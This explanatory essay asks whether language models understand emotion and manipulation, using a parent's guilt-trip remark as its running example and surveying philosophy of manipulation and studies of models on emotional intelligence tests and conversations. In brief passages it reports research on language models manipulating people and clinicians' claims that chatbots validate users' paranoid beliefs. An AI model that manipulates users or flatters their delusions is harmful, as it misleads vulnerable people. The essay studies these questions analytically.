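# Can AI systems understand human emotion and manipulation?

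## What it means to understand an emotion or a manipulation

A language model is an AI system that learns to predict text and is then trained further to hold conversations and carry out tasks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. These systems can name the emotion in a story, console a grieving user or write a message that would make its reader feel guilty, and researchers now give them emotional intelligence tests that psychologists wrote for people. People disagree about whether any of this amounts to understanding, partly because they disagree about how well the models perform and partly because the word "understand" covers several abilities. These abilities tend to occur together in people but may not in machines.

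An ordinary family exchange brings these abilities out. A parent tells a grown child, "Go to your party. I'll be fine here alone, as always." Someone who understood that exchange in full would:

- name the emotion that the words tend to produce, which is guilt
- explain how words that grant permission can produce it
- predict what this particular child will do next
- see what the parent is after, whether or not the parent would admit it
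- know how the guilt feels
- care about the child, the parent or both

People often have some of these abilities without the rest. A con artist may be able to name, explain and predict the guilt, and remember how it feels, without caring about anyone in the house. A small child may feel guilt sharply without knowing what caused it.

### How the remark works

Taken literally, the parent's words give the child permission to go. "I'll be fine" denies any need, but "here alone" suggests the opposite. "As always" implies that the child has neglected the parent before, not just this evening. Because the parent hasn't asked for anything, the child has no request to refuse or negotiate.

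Psychologists call the tactic guilt induction. *From parental psychological control to hidden emotional pressure* (2026), a review of research on children's development, describes parents who stress their own sacrifice, disappointment or suffering to change what a child does, and children who come to feel responsible for the parent's emotions. In *Guilt* (1994), Baumeister, Stillwell and Heatherton reviewed research on guilt between people and found that it appears to arise both from wronging others and from being better off than they are. Going to a party wrongs nobody, but the remark draws the child's attention to how much better their evening will be than the parent's.

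Predicting a person's response takes more than knowing the word for the emotion. Chen, Soenens and colleagues (2016), in *Where Do the Cultural Differences in Dynamics of Controlling Parenting Lie?*, gave 657 teenagers in Belgium and China short written scenes of parents dealing with a child's schoolwork. They distinguished rigid compliance, defiance (doing the opposite of what the parent wants) and negotiation as ways of coping with a parent's pressure. The Belgian teenagers found guilt induction as controlling as more open pressure, while the Chinese teenagers found it less controlling, and rigid compliance was more common among them.

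The subject of the quarrel matters too. Wong and Rote (2025), in *How parents leverage guilt and pride*, asked 142 young people in the United States and 124 in Hong Kong about their upbringing. In both places, those who reported more guilt induction over personal matters also reported poorer relationships with their parents. Over other matters, such as morals or safety, the link appeared only in the American group. Teenagers tend to see their free time, which would include a party, as a personal matter, so some resentment is a fair guess in either place. However, the correlation doesn't show whether the guilt harmed the relationship or resulted from problems already there. Someone who knows that a particular adult child always gives in, or walked out last Christmas, will also predict the reaction better than someone who knows only the group averages.

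### The components of an emotion

An emotion such as guilt has several parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) illustrates these with a hiker who comes upon a grizzly bear. The hiker judges the bear to be dangerous. Psychologists call this step appraisal, an evaluation of what an event means for one's goals. The hiker's heart speeds up and blood pressure rises. The hiker has an unpleasant feeling, and the eyelids lift and the jaw drops. The hiker also has an urge to run, and attention fixes on the bear.

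The child in the doorway has a milder version of this reaction. The appraisal is something like "I am leaving someone who needs me". The stomach may tighten, the feeling is unpleasant, and the urge is to stay, or at least to promise Sunday lunch. The child's face may show little, because some emotions, including regret, have no typical expression.

Theorists disagree about which parts of an emotion are essential. Some define emotions as conscious feelings. In the 1880s, William James held that fear is a person's awareness of their own bodily response to danger. Others define emotions as evaluations of a situation, or as states that motivate action. One objection to James is that people can argue about whether an emotion is justified. The child can answer, "I was here all weekend, I've nothing to feel guilty about." Nobody can argue that way about the taste of chocolate, so an emotion seems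 to include a claim about the world as well as a feeling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, all these definitions face counterexamples, and recent theories try to combine them.

Whether a language model can understand guilt depends partly on whether the core of guilt is an evaluation or a feeling. If it is an evaluation, a system that can work out when people judge that they have let someone down, and what they do next, understands most of it. If it is a feeling, the same system may have learned what leads to guilt and what follows from it without understanding guilt itself, though philosophers dispute whether having the feeling teaches a person anything that a description could not.

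### Kinds of empathy

"Empathy" is also a loose word. Aulbach (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, ethics and empathy*, quotes Decety and Jackson's definition, in which empathy involves experiencing a similarity between one's own feelings and another person's without losing track of whose feelings are whose. Aulbach also reports that computer scientists use the word as an umbrella term for recognising, understanding and expressing emotions. A machine that feels nothing might still do all of that, so it could meet the computer scientists' definition without meeting Decety and Jackson's.

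Cognitive empathy is working out what another person feels and why. Affective empathy is feeling something oneself in response to what another person feels. Empathic concern is caring how another person fares and wanting to help. Suppose a friend has come to collect the child and overhears the parent. The friend may see that guilt will follow and find it funny, which is cognitive empathy without empathic concern. A friend with affective empathy might feel the guilt too and want only to leave the house. One with empathic concern might offer to sit down and talk to the parent.

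The parent also needs a fair amount of cognitive empathy to choose those words so well, if the choice is deliberate.

### Persuasion, deception, coercion and manipulation

Suppose the parent does want the child to stay in. The parent could say that the evenings have been hard lately and ask for company. That would be rational persuasion, because it gives the child a reason and lets the child weigh it against the party. Inventing chest pains would be deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief. Threatening to stop paying the child's rent would be coercion, which works by forcibly restricting a person's options. The actual remark is none of these, because it offers no argument, may contain nothing false, and leaves the child free to go.

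*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), uses "persuasion" for any influence on what someone believes or does. It defines manipulation as persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, and treats deception as a form of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) lists ten everyday tactics that people call manipulative, including guilt trips and gaslighting, which is making someone doubt their own judgement.

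It is hard to say which appeals to emotion get around a person's reason. A graphic warning about smoking appeals to fear, and the Golden Rule works by having people imagine being treated as they treat others, but few would call either manipulative. Causing guilt can also be fair. If the child had promised to stay in after the parent's operation, guilt would fit the facts, and a reminder of the promise would be a good reason not to go out.

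### Whether a manipulator has to intend or understand anything

Philosophers' accounts of what distinguishes manipulation differ on how much has to be going on in the manipulator's mind.

An influential definition from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) describes online manipulation as covert influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. This fits an app that learns to send its offers when a user is tired, but it fits guilt trips poorly, because their targets usually notice them. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* (2022) borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill that closely resembles the party. Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father Mike thinks the city is too dangerous. All weekend he says things like "If you go, your mother and I will be sick with fear!" Janice feels guilty and cancels,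 though Mike need not have hidden anything.

Klenk also objects that if manipulation must stay hidden, a target who sees through a ploy stops it from being manipulation, so whether the parent manipulates depends on how alert the child is. A defender of the secrecy account can reply that the parent's intentions are still hidden, since the parent, if challenged, can always say "I told you to go". But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that targets of guilt trips often know exactly what the other person wants. Klenk thinks the secrecy account works best if it also requires the manipulator to intend to hide the influence. The account requires little understanding, because a statistical pattern in a user's clicks could be enough to locate the weakness.

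Robert Noggle argues that beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters, and emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to make another person's beliefs, attention or emotions fall short of these standards, so the parent manipulates by producing guilt that is excessive or out of place. Philosophers disagree about whose standard applies. In Noggle's 1996 version it is the manipulator's own, so Mike is not manipulating Janice, because he believes she ought to feel guilty. Other philosophers apply an objective standard, under which Mike could still be manipulating her even though he is sincere.

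In 2025 Noggle widened the account to cover pressure by defining manipulation as inducing a mistake and counting action against one's own better judgement as a mistake. That would cover a child who knows the guilt is undeserved but stays home anyway to avoid a week of sighing. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, notes that Noggle's manipulator has to influence people intentionally. The 1996 version also seems to require some understanding, because nobody can regard another person's guilt as misplaced without some idea of when guilt is appropriate.

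Klenk's own account requires less. A manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether the method shows that person any reasons they may have for it. In the party example, the test is whether the parent would have used the same words even if they revealed no reason to stay. The disregard need not be conscious. The account may cover too much, since much ordinary selling would count as manipulation. Klenk accepts this, arguing that manipulation is not always wrong. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) then replaces the manipulator's aim with a function, such as a video recommender's function of keeping people watching. On this version, nobody has to intend or understand anything. Klenk concedes that the account still has to avoid counting too many generative AI systems as manipulative.

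The 2022 paper also suggested that machines might be incapable of any other kind of influence, because most of them could not understand causality, let alone what a reason is. That argument is weaker now that language models readily explain causes and give reasons, so one has to look at the purpose of a given system's messages.

Human cases also give us reason to loosen the requirement that manipulation be intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry retells Kate Manne's story of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who pay her too little attention. The presents seem to be an attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, yet Joan has no conscious intention of doing so. The parent at the door may be like Joan, lonely and sincere, and believe they simply said goodbye. For AI systems, the entry sets out several options. One can drop the requirement of intention, keep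 it and deny that machines manipulate, say that they manipulate in a looser sense, or trace the manipulation to designers who took too little care to prevent it.

None of these accounts requires the manipulator to have felt guilt. On Klenk's later version, a chatbot could manipulate people while understanding nothing about them, so evidence that a system manipulates people is not evidence that it understands them. Understanding does make manipulation more efficient. Farina argues in *From knowing too little to knowing too much* that recognising the target's emotions before and after an attempt helps a manipulator tell whether it worked.

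### How a model learns about emotion from text

Language models learn about emotion largely from what people have written. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary of research on its own model Claude Sonnet 4.5, explains that some grasp of emotion helps with this task because angry and satisfied customers write different messages, and a guilty character acts differently from one who feels in the right. If a novel contains the parent's remark, a model that has learned how such remarks connect to guilt and cancelled plans will predict the next page better than one that has learned only which words tend to follow "party".

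Later training teaches the model to play the part of an assistant. Developers cannot specify the assistant's behaviour for every situation. Where they have not, the model may fall back on patterns of human behaviour it learned in pretraining, including emotional reactions. Anthropic says explicitly that its findings do not show whether a model feels anything.

If we give such a model the parent's remark, we can ask three questions. Can it predict what the child will feel and do? Can it use what it knows to comfort the child, spot the guilt trip or write a more effective one? Does it need to feel anything to understand?

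## Emotional intelligence tests taken by language models

In some tests of emotional intelligence, people rate themselves. Others contain questions about what someone would feel, or what would help that person, and each answer is marked right or wrong. Researchers can give these questions to a language model word for word and compare its score with people's.

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five tests to six models: ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times, in separate conversations, in December 2024 and January 2025. The models averaged 81% correct, and the lowest-scoring model, Gemini, got 76%. The people who took the tests when psychologists first tried them out averaged 56%.

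| Test | What the test-taker does | What decides the right answer | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEU (emotion understanding) | Picks the likeliest emotion in a short scene, or its likeliest cause | Appraisal theory | 78% | 60% |
| GEMOK-Blends (emotion knowledge) | Picks the two emotions in a longer story | Typical signs of each emotion, from theory and research | 85% | 67% |
| STEM (emotion management) | Picks the most effective action for someone who is upset | Experts | 78% | 52% |
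| GECo Regulation | Picks two thoughts to have after a setback at work | Research on helpful and unhelpful ways of coping | 86% | 56% |
| GECo Management | Picks a way to deal with an upset colleague or client | Conflict management theory | 75% | 45% |

Questions that most people got right also tended to be easier for the models, with a correlation of 0.46. Schlegel and colleagues suggest that people and models may use the cues in the text similarly.

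### Where the right answers come from

One STEU question reads: "A supervisor who is unpleasant to work for leaves Alfonso's work." The test-taker has to say whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The expected answer is relief.

That answer comes from the psychologist Ira Roseman's version of appraisal theory. Mohoric, in *Test of Understanding Emotions*, lists seven dimensions on which, according to Roseman, people evaluate a situation. Anyone who knows all seven evaluations should be able to predict the emotion. Four of them are enough for Alfonso:

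- Does the event concern something he wants or something he wants to avoid? He wants to avoid an unpleasant supervisor, which the theory calls a punishment.
- Is the punishment present or absent? It is absent, because the supervisor has gone.
- Is the outcome certain? It is. If Alfonso had only heard a rumour, the answer would be hope.
- Who caused it? Nothing suggests that Alfonso did, and regret would need him to have done something he wishes he hadn't.

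In a chart by Roseman, Spindel and Jose, the certain absence of a punishment produces relief and the certain presence of a reward produces joy. Joy would therefore be the right answer if Alfonso had been given the supervisor's job.

A real person in Alfonso's position might feel something else, such as delight, worry about who comes next, or guilt because his complaint got the supervisor sacked. Because Alfonso is fictional, a correct answer means only that the test-taker agrees with the theory. Roseman and colleagues did find evidence for the theory, in a significant match between its predictions and the appraisals that went with particular emotions. The thesis that introduced the STEU, *New approaches to measuring emotional intelligence*, argues that the meaning of a score is clearer when the key is based on a standard like this than when it is based on majority opinion.

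The other tests also rely on theories or experts. In the GECo Management test, conflict management theory determines when the right answer is to accommodate, collaborate, compromise, compete or avoid, and each is correct for four of the 20 questions. None of the five tests checks answers against what a particular person reports having felt.

### Does a high score show understanding?

*Could AI understand emotions better than we do*, a University of Geneva press release about the study, includes the claim that "these AIs not only understand emotions" but also grasp what emotionally intelligent behaviour involves. The paper concludes, more cautiously, that the models' responses are consistent with accurate knowledge of emotions.

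The human average is a weak baseline. For four of the five tests it comes from undergraduates or a mix of students and university staff, and for the fifth it comes from 180 online workers. Other groups have scored higher. *Heartificial Intelligence* (Williams and Rosman, 2025) compared 11 models, tested between June and November 2024, with 118 psychology students in Sydney who averaged 71% on the STEU. The three best models were GPT-4o at 80%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 73% and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 71%, so two of them scored about the same as the students.

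The people's 56% on GECo Regulation is also odd, because random picking would earn 50% on average. Each question offers four thoughts, two helpful and two unhelpful, and you pick two. In one question, a boss ignores your success on a big project and complains that you neglected the others. People probably know more about coping than their score suggests, but the test asks what they *would* think, and an honest person may admit that they would decide the boss is always unfair. The paper says that the models received the original instructions, but Mortillaro told The Star's *Are you more emotionally intelligent than an AI chatbot?* (2025) that the researchers asked for the best answer. Part of the gap on this test may therefore reflect the difference between what people do and what a model identifies as ideal.

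Models may also have seen the questions in training, since they train on text from the web and *Assessing EI*, an online supplement, lists the STEU questions with the correct answers in bold. However, ChatGPT-4 scored only 72% on the STEU, which is low for a model that had memorized the answers. The models' best result was on GECo Regulation, whose questions are under copyright, so Schlegel and colleagues could not print them. Memorization may have helped with some answers, but it doesn't explain the scores as a whole.

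Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, found that telling a model about its user can change its score on the STEU, which is harder to reconcile with understanding. They gave 15 models the test, leaving out nine questions whose answers might reasonably vary with a person's background, then repeated it with a profile of the user added to the model's instructions. The profile had nothing to do with the characters in the questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 91% to 80% when the user was privileged and to 77% when the user was disadvantaged. Accuracy changed significantly in 11 of the 15 models, though in some by less than a percentage point. Someone who understands why Alfonso is relieved shouldn't change their answer on learning that the person asking is poor. Irrelevant details sway people too, so the result doesn't rule out understanding, but it suggests that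 a score from a test without user information overstates how reliable a model will be once it remembers things about its user.

The format also helps the models, because all five tests include the right answer among the options, while someone comforting a friend has to come up with a reply. The tests also come from Australia and Switzerland, and Schlegel and colleagues warn that the answers counted as correct may be wrong elsewhere. That could happen if people in different places judge the same behavior differently, as the Belgian and Chinese teenagers did with guilt-inducing parents.

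These tests may partly measure general ability. Paech (2023) introduced EQ-Bench, in which models predict how strongly the characters in a dialogue feel various emotions. Models' scores correlated at 0.97 with their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The pattern is weaker in people. *Measurement of ability emotional intelligence (EI)* reports that people's STEU scores correlate with their intelligence test scores, but their STEM scores do not. This doesn't necessarily count against the models, because inferring "relief" from "the supervisor left" takes reasoning, and a system that reasons well in general should be good at it.

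### Writing new questions

In the second part of their study, Schlegel and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests, including the answers. This is harder to explain by memory than the first part. In *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, a post about the study, they argue that the ability to both solve and construct such tests reflects "a high level of conceptual ...".

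The researchers first checked that ChatGPT-4 had not just reworded the original test scenarios. A group of 434 people compared its 105 scenarios with the originals and found no close match for 88% of the new ones. Most of the remaining pairs shared a topic, such as fear of flying, but differed in the details. Then 467 people in the United Kingdom and the United States each took one original test and ChatGPT-4's version of it, without knowing that an AI had written one of them. They averaged 62% on the originals and 63% on the new versions.

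These averages are nearly equal, but scores on some individual tests differed widely, and in opposite directions. On the short form of the STEM, people scored 69% on the original and 93% on ChatGPT-4's version, which was too easy to distinguish stronger test-takers from weaker ones. On GEMOK-Blends, they scored 68% on the original and 47% on ChatGPT-4's version. ChatGPT-4's questions could have been harder, or some of its answers could have been wrong. Answers to its STEU questions were also only weakly related to one another, with an internal consistency of 0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect, though the original's was only 0.41. Still, people who did well on an original test tended to do well on its new version, with an average correlation of 0.46.

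ChatGPT-4 also had help. It had just solved the original questions, the researchers had corrected its mistakes, and they revised their prompts until the new questions had the right form. But it still had to keep whatever produces the emotion while changing the rest of the story. If the new story replaced Alfonso's unpleasant supervisor with a kind one, for example, the answer would no longer be relief. For most of the tests, people's answers agreed with ChatGPT-4's answer key about as often as with the original key, or more often. This is better evidence than the 81% score that ChatGPT-4 had usable knowledge of how situations lead to emotions.

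### Asking a model how much it feels

Williams and Rosman tested both cognitive and affective empathy. They conclude that large models consistently outperformed people on the cognitive tests, but some of the comparisons are generous to the models. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got perfect scores on a set of short stories about lies, bluffs and misunderstandings, where the highest-scoring human group was eight-year-olds. On a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes, GPT-4o averaged 83% and master's students 67%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 40%.

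Williams and Rosman tested affective empathy with the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, on which people rate themselves. Psychology undergraduates had averaged about 44 points. GPT-4o scored 14, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 12.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 12, while five other models scored zero. The researchers take the low scores as a sign that language models lack genuine emotional experience.

They may well be right about that, but the questionnaire is weak evidence for it. A person filling it in can recall how they felt when a friend was crying, whereas a model produces the answer that its training makes likely, and developers train assistants in how to describe themselves. A company could raise its model's score by training it to describe itself more warmly, but the higher score would be no better as evidence.

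The problem is clearest in the smallest models. TinyLlama scored 24% on the STEU, where guessing would earn about 20%, so it probably could not follow the questions. Its score of zero on the empathy questionnaire is hardly evidence about its inner life. Williams and Rosman acknowledge that researchers dispute whether such questionnaires measure affective empathy even in people.

In *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI*, a paper funded by the AI company Inflection AI, Parks, Atluru and colleagues (2025) propose leaving feeling out of the tests. They would instead score whether a system detects an emotion, explains it, responds well and adapts. All the tests so far stop after one answer, but they say some of these abilities, such as repairing a misstep, appear only over several turns of conversation.

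### The clinicians' objection

Frances and Ruffalo, who teach psychiatry in the United States, accept that chatbots outscore people on emotional intelligence tests. But in *How Can We Make Supersmart Chatbots More Emotionally Intelligent?* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), they argue that chatbots are often inept with real people, especially those with psychiatric symptoms. If a user writes that they are terrified because their colleagues are plotting against them, a skilled therapist would take the terror seriously while gently questioning the plot. Frances and Ruffalo say chatbots frequently validate both the terror and the belief in the plot. The STEU would test whether a chatbot knows that people who believe in a plot feel afraid, but a chatbot can know this without knowing when to stop agreeing with them.

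The distinction is good, but the article offers little evidence of how often chatbots fail in this way. The only paper it cites for the failures is about delusional experiences that emerged from chatbot use, and a set of such cases can't show a rate. Frances and Ruffalo propose a proper test, in which experienced therapists would judge replies from chatbots and human clinicians without knowing which was which. They predict that current chatbots "would fail decisively", but report no such trial.

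*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 480 questions and tasks in English and Chinese. In one task, the models rated the suicide risk in written cases on a five-level scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the experts' rating in 72% of the English cases, GPT-5 in 64%, and the Chinese model GLM-4.5 in 46%. When the signals conflicted, most models overestimated the danger. Several rated a user as at higher risk because of bleak remarks about work, although the user was looking forward to a holiday. A model could overrate the risk in a written case and still make the mistake that worries Frances and Ruffalo, which is agreeing too readily with the person it is talking to.

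### Tests that use conversation

Lv and colleagues also compared the models' replies to people in distress, which produced a different ranking. GPT-5 was among the best at identifying emotions but came eighth of nine for its English replies and last for its Chinese ones. Kimi K2 came first in English, though it scored lower than GPT-5 on the factual questions (47% against 54%). GPT-5 won only 1.4% of the direct comparisons between the two models' English replies, excluding ties.

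In one of the Chinese tasks, for example, a woman has cooked a candlelit dinner for her anniversary. Her husband comes home late with no gift, although he had recently reminded a colleague about the colleague's wife's birthday. The reply from Doubao, another Chinese model, pointed out that this hurt because he could remember a colleague's occasion but forget hers. GPT-5's reply briefly acknowledged her feelings, then gave a structured list of options.

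GPT-5's low ranking for conversation seems to have been largely due to its manner. It came last for naturalness in both languages but second in English for helping people cope with their emotions, so a low conversation ranking doesn't show that a model has misread the person. All nine models had trouble with emotions that people hide. In one example, a wife who has caught her husband deleting his messages to an ex-girlfriend asks whether he would like her to leave the two of them alone. The expected answer is dissatisfaction or anger. No model got more than 38% of these questions right in English, but the scoring was strict, because an answer had to exactly match the label that experts had chosen from a list of 62 emotions.

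*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on whole conversations. Eleven American adults held 200 conversations with chatbots on topics such as money, friends and politics. After each conversation, they reviewed it turn by turn, marked how the chatbot had behaved and how they would have liked it to behave, and wrote the reply they would have preferred. Eleven other models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the conversations and tried to predict these judgements.

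Opus 4.7 was the best model at predicting which of two replies a participant preferred, choosing correctly 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ranked the replies in an order that was slightly negatively correlated with the participants' own rankings. Yet Opus 4.7 came last on a related task, which was to answer yes-or-no questions about what the participant wanted from the chatbot. It scored 77%, compared with 83% for the best model. Skill at one part of an emotional conversation was a poor predictor of skill at the others, which is a reason to distrust any single score for emotional intelligence.

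The results are also relevant to the clinicians' worry about vulnerable users. All 11 models were worse at following the moods of participants who had a mental health or developmental diagnosis. Only five participants had one, and Lubrano and colleagues suspect that the list of mood words suited them less well, so the test may account for some of the gap. The models were better, however, at judging how the chatbot had behaved when the participant had anxiety or depression.

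Whole conversations are expensive to mark by hand, so some benchmarks use a language model as the judge. The current version of EQ-Bench, for example, uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 to compare models' performances in difficult role-plays. Lubrano and colleagues also tried a model as judge, but its marks for the quality of replies were only weakly related to the scores based on what participants had said. Such a judge may give higher marks to replies that sound caring than to replies the person wanted.

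People find this task hard too. Three human annotators tried to predict the participants' preferences in seven of the conversations. One did no better than chance, and the best got 72% right. The sample is too small to show whether people or models are better at the task, but it shows no sign of the 25-point lead the models had on the multiple-choice tests.

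## Guessing what a particular person felt

Researchers can ask a real person what they felt, then score guesses by other people or a model against the answer. The emotion the person reports is called a first-person label. There is no such label for Alfonso, whose unpleasant supervisor left, because he is a fictional character in a test question.

Guessing the emotion a person reported is harder than matching an answer key based on theory. The STEU's scenes are written so that the clues point to one emotion, but people writing about their own lives leave out whatever they expect their readers to know. They may also feel several things at once, or react in a way that no theory predicts. The test is also fairer, because guesses are judged against what the person reported feeling rather than what a theorist thinks they should have felt.

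A model can match onlookers' judgments of what a person felt more closely than it matches the person's own account. In *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective*, Tak and Gratch (2024) used 200 short stories that other researchers had written to suggest one of 20 emotions. GPT-4 rated each story on questions such as how pleasant the event was and who caused it. A simple classifier using ten of these ratings identified the intended emotion 94.5% of the time, compared with 45.8% when it used people's ratings. Part of that gap arises because people disagree with one another, while GPT-4 gives nearly the same ratings each time. Tak and Gratch also tested GPT-4 on descriptions that both the writers and outside readers had labelled. It judged the situations much as an average onlooker would, agreeing more closely with the readers than with the writers. A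 test scored by onlookers would therefore have overstated how well GPT-4 identified what the writers felt.

First-person labels can also be wrong, because people can misreport their feelings. They may have forgotten, lack the right word or prefer to seem grateful rather than envious, and researchers have no independent way to check. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had people label their own social media posts, some of them months old. The instructions asked which emotions the post *expressed*, so someone who had congratulated a rival while resenting them could fairly tick "admiration". The researchers also looked for labels that nothing in the post could justify, and flagged 9.2%. They kept these in the data, because a label that puzzles a reader may still be true. For these reasons, even an excellent guesser would fall short of a perfect score.

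### Models compared with strangers

*Reading between the lines* (Oded, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) compared how accurately GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and 127 students judged the emotions of people telling complex emotional stories from their own lives on video. The models received only the transcripts. Some students read the same transcripts, while others watched the videos and could see the narrators' faces and hear their voices. The models judged both positive and negative emotions at least as accurately as the students.

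Faces and voices may still carry information that the words lack. But the words alone were enough for the models to keep up with people who also had the faces and voices, and Oded and colleagues suggest that people may not make full use of what they hear. Because "equal or better" includes a tie, the finding is stronger evidence that the models matched people than that they surpassed them.

The researchers also changed their term for the models' ability. The abstract of the preprint, *Reading Between the Lines*, calls it "empathic accuracy", the usual term for judging correctly what another person feels. The published abstract calls it "emotional-appraisal" and keeps "empathic accuracy" for the students. As both abstracts note, this skill in people is often tied to feeling and motivation. The experiment tested only whether the judgements were right, which is a matter of cognitive empathy.

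Li and colleagues ran a similar contest with social media posts. They recruited 123 users in the United States, who supplied screenshots of 729 of their own posts and labelled each one from a list of 27 emotions plus "neutral". For each post, six other people tried to pick the author's labels. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. The researchers gave the same screenshots to five models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

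Because a post can have several labels, a simple percentage of right answers won't do. Suppose authors marked "love" on ten posts. A reader marks it on eight, and four of those are among the authors' ten. The reader's precision, the share of their guesses that were right, is 4 out of 8, or 0.50. Their recall, the share of the authors' labels that they found, is 4 out of 10, or 0.40. F1 combines the two and stays low if either is low:

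F1 = (2 × precision × recall) / (precision + recall)

For this reader, that comes to 0.40 / 0.90, or 0.44. Li and colleagues calculated the scores for each label and averaged them. They did the same after merging the 28 labels into seven broad groups, such as joy, anger and fear.

| Who guessed | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with seven groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
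| Readers similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Other readers | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |

Putting the models' average precision and recall into the formula gives 0.43 instead of 0.40. Both figures are correct, because the average of several F1 scores is different from the F1 of average precision and recall. For example, a reader might rarely mark "love" but always be right when they do (precision 1.0, recall 0.2), and mark "relief" far too often but never miss it (precision 0.2, recall 1.0). Their F1 is 0.33 for each emotion, so their average F1 is 0.33. But their average precision and average recall are both 0.6, so the formula would give 0.6 and make a reader who did badly on both emotions look fairly good.

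The models outperformed readers who resembled the author entirely because they had higher recall. When a model named an emotion, it was right about as often as those readers were, but the models named more emotions and so found more of the right ones. Naming more emotions tends to lower precision, so matching the readers' precision took some skill. Authors labelled about 6% of their own posts neutral and the human readers about 4%, while the models labelled only 0.1% neutral, or roughly one post.

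The way the researchers combined the guesses may also have favoured the models. In a post-by-post comparison, a label counted only if most of a group had chosen it. Three people who disagree may share few labels, whereas the five models tended to agree. On at least half the posts, none of the author's labels won a majority among the readers who differed from the author. When Li and colleagues scored those readers individually, their F1 averaged 0.28, so the majority vote understates how well they guessed.

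Readers similar to the author equalled or beat the models on grief, sadness and curiosity. With 28 labels to compare, a few exceptions could be chance. Negative emotions were also less common in the posts, so the scores for grief probably rest on few examples. The similar readers' own experience of loss wouldn't explain the result for curiosity, and the readers who differed from the author had presumably lost people too.

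### How much the guesses miss

The models had the highest scores, but those scores were still low. Merging the labels raised everyone's F1, but only to 0.54 for the models, so the errors went beyond confusing similar emotions such as joy and excitement. Li and colleagues read through the posts and found that guessers did best where the author had nearly named the emotion, with words like "happy" or "thank you". One of the hard posts introduced a ringneck dove called Toki, with a smiley. Its author had labelled it love, excitement and optimism. A stranger might guess the first two, but the optimism depends on something the post doesn't mention. Other hard posts were replies from Reddit discussions that the guessers couldn't see, or contained emotional language although the author had chosen "neutral".

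Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Unfeeling*, sound much more negative about models. They collected over 33,000 Reddit posts in which people had written phrases like "I feel panicked", blanked out the emotion word and had 14 language models fill it in. The missing words included 251 emotions. Without worked examples, no model supplied the exact word more than 32% of the time.

Shu and colleagues also used a measure that allowed for synonyms. They described each word by ten yes-or-no features: whether people associate it with each of eight basic emotions, such as fear or trust, and whether they associate it with positive or negative sentiment. "Angry" and "furious" share the same features, so either could replace the other. GPT-4o scored highest on this measure, at 39%. Its score rose to 44% when the researchers first showed it four similar posts with their answers. Telling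 the models to reason step by step didn't help and made most of them worse.

These figures are low partly because a guess had to match on all ten features. When the researchers gave credit for partial matches, GPT-4o's F1 was 0.71, compared with 0.32 for random answers. It usually identified the general character of the feeling but missed part of it. Some common wording errors were slight, such as "grateful" where the person had written "thankful". Others lost more of the meaning, as when the better models fell back on "anxious" and "frustrated" for feelings that people described as restless, agitated, demoralized or stressed.

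The exact-word score may be a poor measure of how well a model reads people. RoBERTa, a small model from 2019 trained by filling in blanks, got 32%, slightly more than GPT-4o did without examples, though few people would expect it to understand emotions better. Its score suggests that much of this task is knowing which words people tend to write after "I feel".

*Fluent but Unfeeling* also has no human guessers to compare the models with, so Shu and colleagues could report only how often models failed to match the author. Oded and Li could report that models did as well as people or better. If Li and colleagues had tested only models, an F1 of 0.40 might have led them to an equally negative conclusion.

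Shu and colleagues later asked three emotion experts to review 213 posts for which GPT-4o had chosen a word with different features from the author's. The experts judged which word fitted better without knowing which was the author's. The majority preferred GPT-4o's word in 97 cases and the author's in 89. In the rest, they found both words equally good or reached no majority. All three experts agreed on only 36% of the posts, so the preference for GPT-4o's words is weak.

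Even if the experts had strongly preferred GPT-4o's words, that would not have shown that GPT-4o knew the feelings of the posts' authors better than the authors did, because the experts were onlookers too. GPT-4 had already turned out to judge as onlookers do. The experts tended to choose GPT-4o's words because they were more specific or fitted the definition of an emotion, and the authors' words because they suited the rest of the post. If the experts' choices had counted as the correct answers, GPT-4o would have scored points for words that the authors had not chosen.

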